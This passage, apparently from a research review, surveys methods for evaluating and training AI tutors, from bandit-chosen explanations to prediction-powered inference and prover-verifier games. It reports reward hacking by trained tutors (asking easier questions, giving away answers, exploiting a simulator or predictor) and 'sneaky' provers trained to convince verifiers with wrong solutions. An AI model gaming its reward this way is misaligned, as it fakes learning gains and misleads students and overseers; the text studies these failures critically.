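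As in any trial, dropouts can bias the result, so researchers have to report how many students in each group reached the test question. Students may also get help at home, which the platform can't detect.

Splitting students equally between explanations also means that many keep getting the worse one while the experiment runs. AXIS (Williams et al., 2016) shifts students towards the better explanations as evidence accumulates. It asks learners to explain the problems they solve, shows these explanations to later learners, and asks them to rate how helpful each one was on a ten-point scale. The system uses this rating as the reward it tries to maximise.

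AXIS uses Thompson sampling to choose which explanation to show each learner. For each explanation, it keeps a range of plausible values for the average rating. When a new learner arrives, it draws a random value from each range, shows the explanation with the highest draw, and updates that explanation's range after the learner rates it. Suppose one explanation averages 8 from 100 learners and another averages 7 from three. The second has a much wider range, so it will often get the higher draw, and AXIS will keep showing it to learners until its quality is clearer.

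In a randomised experiment, people who received explanations from AXIS learned more than people who solved the same problems and saw only the answers. They did not learn significantly more or less than people who read an experienced instructor's explanations, though this doesn't prove that the two sets of explanations were equally good. The result is encouraging for explanations written by learners, but ratings are a risky reward because the features that raise them don't always help people learn.

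A platform could instead reward an explanation when the learner solves a later problem alone. The system would learn more slowly, since it would have to assign explanations for days or weeks before the first results arrived. Sending more students to the explanations that have done best so far also complicates the analysis, because an explanation that does poorly early on by chance is shown to few other students, so its average tends to stay too low. Researchers can avoid this by dividing a fixed share of students evenly among the explanations and estimating the transfer effect from those students alone.

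### Reusing problems and forecasting delayed scores

A team that runs many trials needs a supply of test problems whose difficulty it already knows. Researchers can build one by giving each problem to several hundred people and fitting a model such as

chance of solving the problem = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the problem's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of solving the problem, and a 27% chance of solving one that is one unit harder. The model can therefore put people who solved different problems on the same scale. This lets a team give each participant different problems, compare trials from different years, and save some problems for later.

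The model assumes that a harder problem is harder for everyone. An explanation can make this assumption false, as the recipe for the screening problem did, so near and far transfer need separate scales. The team also has to retire any problem that appears online, because participants could find it or a language model could be trained on it.

Waiting two weeks for every result is slow, so teams would like to predict the delayed score from an early one. An early score is useful for this only if explanations that raise it also raise the delayed score. The three-in-a-row rule in the Tennessee tutoring trial, for example, improved practice results but not scores a week later. A correlation between people's early and delayed scores doesn't show that an explanation that raises one will raise the other, since able students do well on both whatever they have read.

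To check the link, a team could collect earlier trials that measured both immediate and delayed outcomes and compare the effects. If delayed effects were consistently about 40% of immediate ones, the team would forecast a delayed effect of 4 points for a new explanation with an immediate effect of 10. This works only for explanations like those in the earlier trials. For instance, a forecast based only on trials of counting lessons would have missed how much Ruscio's formula group forgot.

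### Correcting many cheap scores with a few human results

A team can combine an imperfect proxy measure with a smaller number of delayed tests. Suppose 5,000 students on a platform study explanation B and take a quiz the same day. The team picks 400 of them at random for a delayed test, on which they average 52%. On the quiz, those 400 averaged 64% and the other 4,600 averaged 62%. The 400 were therefore probably slightly stronger than the rest, and 52% is probably a little too high as an estimate of how all 5,000 would do on the delayed test.

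Prediction-powered inference is a method of making this correction. In the version that Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced, the estimate of the average delayed score is

estimate = Ȳₙ + λ × (f̄_N − f̄ₙ)

Here Ȳₙ is the average delayed score of the n people who took the delayed test, f̄ₙ is their average on the proxy, and f̄_N is the proxy average of the N people who took only the quiz. The weight λ determines how much the proxy counts. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 52 + 0.5 × (62 − 64), or 51%. Even a large bias in the proxy doesn't have to bias the estimate. If the quiz were so easy that everyone scored 20 points higher, both proxy averages would rise by 20 points and the estimate would still be 51%.

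The proxy does affect how precise the estimate is. Its variance is

σ_Y² ÷ n + λ²σ_f² × (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ × Cov(Y, f) ÷ n

where σ_Y² and σ_f² are the variances of the delayed and proxy scores, and Cov(Y, f) is their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. The first term is the variance without the proxy. The second is the noise that the proxy adds, and the third is the noise that it removes. The weight that makes the total smallest is

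λ* = Cov(Y, f) ÷ [(1 + n/N) × σ_f²]

With this weight, the variance becomes

(σ_Y² ÷ n) × [1 − ρ² × N ÷ (n + N)]

where ρ is the correlation between people's proxy and delayed scores. If N is so large that we can treat it as unlimited, N ÷ (n + N) is about 1 and the proxy multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that the number of delayed tests needed falls in the same proportion. The transfer effect is the difference between two such estimates, so if ρ is the same in both groups, the saving is the same too.

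| Correlation between proxy and delayed score | Delayed tests saved | Delayed tests per group, instead of 410 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 373 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 308 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 209 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 78 |

A moderately good proxy therefore saves much less than one might expect, and slightly less still in practice because N is limited. With 400 delayed tests and 4,600 other quiz scores, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 23%.

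The method requires the people who take the delayed test to be a random sample of the whole group. If the team invites everyone and only the keen students return, the correction is unreliable, because the link between quiz and delayed scores may differ for those who stayed away.

Researchers can also use a proxy to make an ordinary trial more precise. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) has a language model predict each participant's outcome from information such as written text, then uses the predictions to adjust for chance differences between groups. The estimated effect stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

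A simulated learner's scores can also serve as the proxy for estimating averages, but not for judging individual explanations. Suppose two models each write 1,000 explanations, and a team wants to know which model's explanations teach better on average. A simulated learner scores all 2,000, and the team tests a random 20 from each model on people. The same formula then corrects each model's simulated average, even if the simulator exaggerates every gain. The team still wouldn't know how well any one of the 1,960 untested explanations works with people.

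With so few human results, a weak proxy can make the estimate worse, because the team has to estimate the weight λ from the same small sample. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate that if the scores follow a bell curve, the method helps only when the correlation is at least 1 ÷ √(n − 2). This minimum is 0.24 for 20 explanations and 0.05 for 410 people. Confidence intervals can also be too narrow unless researchers estimate λ on one half of the data and apply it to the other. Splitting the data this way raises the minimum correlation for 20 explanations to 0.35.

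### Rewarding tutors for what learners do next

Once a team can score explanations by what people do afterwards, it can try to train a model to raise that score. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Using people to score these outputs would be too expensive and slow. One project described below simulated eight conversations for each of 10,000 problems. If people took part instead, at $10 each for a conversation and delayed test, one pass through the problems would cost $800,000, and each reward would take two weeks to arrive.

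Adak and colleagues found that 15 of the 88 papers they audited trained a model specifically for tutoring. They describe a trade-off between rewards given after every reply, which are easy for a model to learn from but easy to game, and delayed outcomes, which reflect student learning more closely but are noisy.

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used a reward of the first kind. They collected several possible replies for each point in a set of mathematics tutoring conversations and scored each one by

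score = ½ × (predicted chance that the student's next answer is right) + ½ × (rating for teaching quality)

One language model predicted whether a student's next answer would be correct after each tutor reply, and GPT-4o rated the replies. The researchers then trained a small model to prefer the higher-scoring replies. The predicted chance of a correct next answer was 65% with the trained model as the tutor, 49% with GPT-4o as the tutor and 45% with the original human tutors.

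The trained tutor achieved this mainly by asking easier questions. In one conversation, a student was working out the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 a half dozen. GPT-4o told her the profit on each half dozen and asked for the total. The trained tutor asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" A student is more likely to answer an easy question correctly whether or not she has learned anything, though breaking a problem into steps can be good teaching. No real students took part, as the researchers acknowledge, and the model that predicted the answers during training also scored the final result, so the tutor may have learned to exploit that model's errors.

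Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded whole conversations instead. Their tutor talked with a language model playing a student, which then attempted the problem several times. The reward was

reward = share of attempts solved − p × (1 if any judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

The judges were language models that checked whether the tutor had been helpful and had avoided giving away the answer. The penalty p set how much weight their verdict carried.

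| Tutor | Gain in problems solved | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained with a penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0, for comparison | 4.3 points | 0.9% |

Without a penalty, training produced a tutor that told the student the answer. The penalty mostly stopped this, but the student model still solved the same problem it had just discussed, with the conversation in view, so the gains measure assisted performance. LearnLM's low score is another reason for doubt, since real pupils did well with a version of LearnLM that human tutors supervised.

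Yang and colleagues used their simulated chess player, StudentSim, to train a tutor. The tutor saw a position and a real player's bad move, and wrote guidance. StudentSim read the guidance and chose a new move, and a chess engine measured how much better that move was. A second tutor was trained the same way but with GPT-5.4 as the student, and a third had no reinforcement learning. Eight competitive players then gave 74 sets of ratings.

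| Tutor | Responses without a misleading error | Quality of guidance (1 to 5) | Fit to the student (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

These results don't isolate the value of a realistic simulated student. The StudentSim reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a score for following the intended teaching style, and the GPT-5.4 reward had neither. Those additions closely match what the first and third columns measure, where StudentSim's lead is largest. On the quality of guidance, its lead over the GPT-5.4 tutor is only 0.23 points. The ratings also don't measure whether anyone who read the guidance played better afterwards.

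Of these training projects, only the Taipei trial measured what real students could do alone. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 1,047 students from ten high schools in a five-month Python course and analysed 770 of them. Everyone had the same lessons and chatbot, so the trial didn't compare explanations. A program chose the difficulty of the next practice problem for half the students, while the others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

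The program estimated each student's starting level, learning speed and highest attainable level in a topic. It updated these estimates from the student's attempts and conversations with the chatbot, simulated many possible sequences of problems, and used the most promising one to choose the difficulty of the next problem. At the end of the course, students took a written exam without digital devices. Students given the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28).

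The program chose problems to optimise its own estimate of mastery, without using the exam, so the exam was a fair check on whether optimising that estimate had led to learning. However, students with the adaptive sequence spent more time on about the same number of problems, and the extra time statistically accounted for nearly all of the gain. The program may have kept students working for longer without making each hour more productive.

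### Training for solutions that people can check

Another line of research trains models to write solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, set up a game between a large language model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier. The prover solves school mathematics problems and earns a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role, or with incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the models train in alternating rounds.

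As training went on, people working under a time limit judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. Kirchner and colleagues conclude that solutions a small model can check more easily are also easier for people to check. But if the helpful solutions were mostly right, the same pattern could have appeared because people became more willing to accept whatever they read. Telling these explanations apart would require the rates at which people accepted right and wrong solutions, as in the studies of persuasion.

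Training for checkable solutions also made the model less accurate, an effect known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the original prover got about 60% of problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee divide the work between a solver, which finds the answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. The translator's solutions were right 56.9% of the time, nearly matching the solver's 57.0%, while a prover trained by a method similar to the original got 22.3%. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

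Someone who can check a solution may be unable to produce one. A reader of the screening explanation can confirm that 9% of 990 is about 89, that 9 plus 89 is 98, and that 9 divided by 98 is about 9%, without knowing why those were the right numbers to combine. She might not be able to solve the next problem if it is about a spam filter. Checking could still be good practice, as Trattner predicts, but neither project tested what people could do after reading the solutions. The sneaky solutions might be useful for such a test, which needs convincing explanations that are wrong.

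### How training can game the score

Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including methods that don't help anyone learn. The tutor that gave away answers is the clearest case. Judges can penalise this, but rewarding the tutor when the learner solves a different problem is safer because it removes the incentive. Telling a learner that the answer to the screening problem is 9% won't help them if the answer to the next problem is 25%.

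A tutor could still learn to teach to the test. If the reward comes from a fixed set of problems about rare diseases, all with the original detection and false-alarm rates, training could favour a tutor that teaches people to multiply the prevalence by ten. Changing only the disease wouldn't expose this shortcut, so the final test needs new problems with different rates and some far-transfer problems, preferably written by people who haven't seen the tutor's explanations.

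A reward based on average gains can also favour learners who are easy to teach. Suppose one tutor raises strong students' scores by 20 points and weak students' by nothing, while another raises everyone's by 9. In a class with equal numbers of strong and weak students, the first tutor's average gain is 10 points, so it would earn the higher reward. Researchers can guard against this by reporting results separately for each level of starting skill and by setting a minimum gain for the weakest group. Chung and colleagues reported separate results and found a difference that an average would hide, with beginners gaining 0.215 standard deviations from the adaptive sequence and students who already knew some Python gaining almost nothing (0.008).

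When the reward comes from a simulated learner, the tutor may also learn wording that works on the simulator but not on people. A simulator whose scores matched people's well before training could match them much less afterwards, because training has steered the tutor towards the simulator's mistakes. The team therefore has to keep testing samples of the tutor's latest explanations on people. If the simulated scores keep rising while people's scores stay level, further training against that simulator is probably pointless.

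These tests have to stay out of training. If a team tries 50 versions of a tutor and releases the one with the best human score, that score is too high, for the same reason that the winner's score is too high in a first round of testing. The released version needs one more delayed test, with new people and new problems. At the prices above, testing it against ordinary practice would cost about $12,600.
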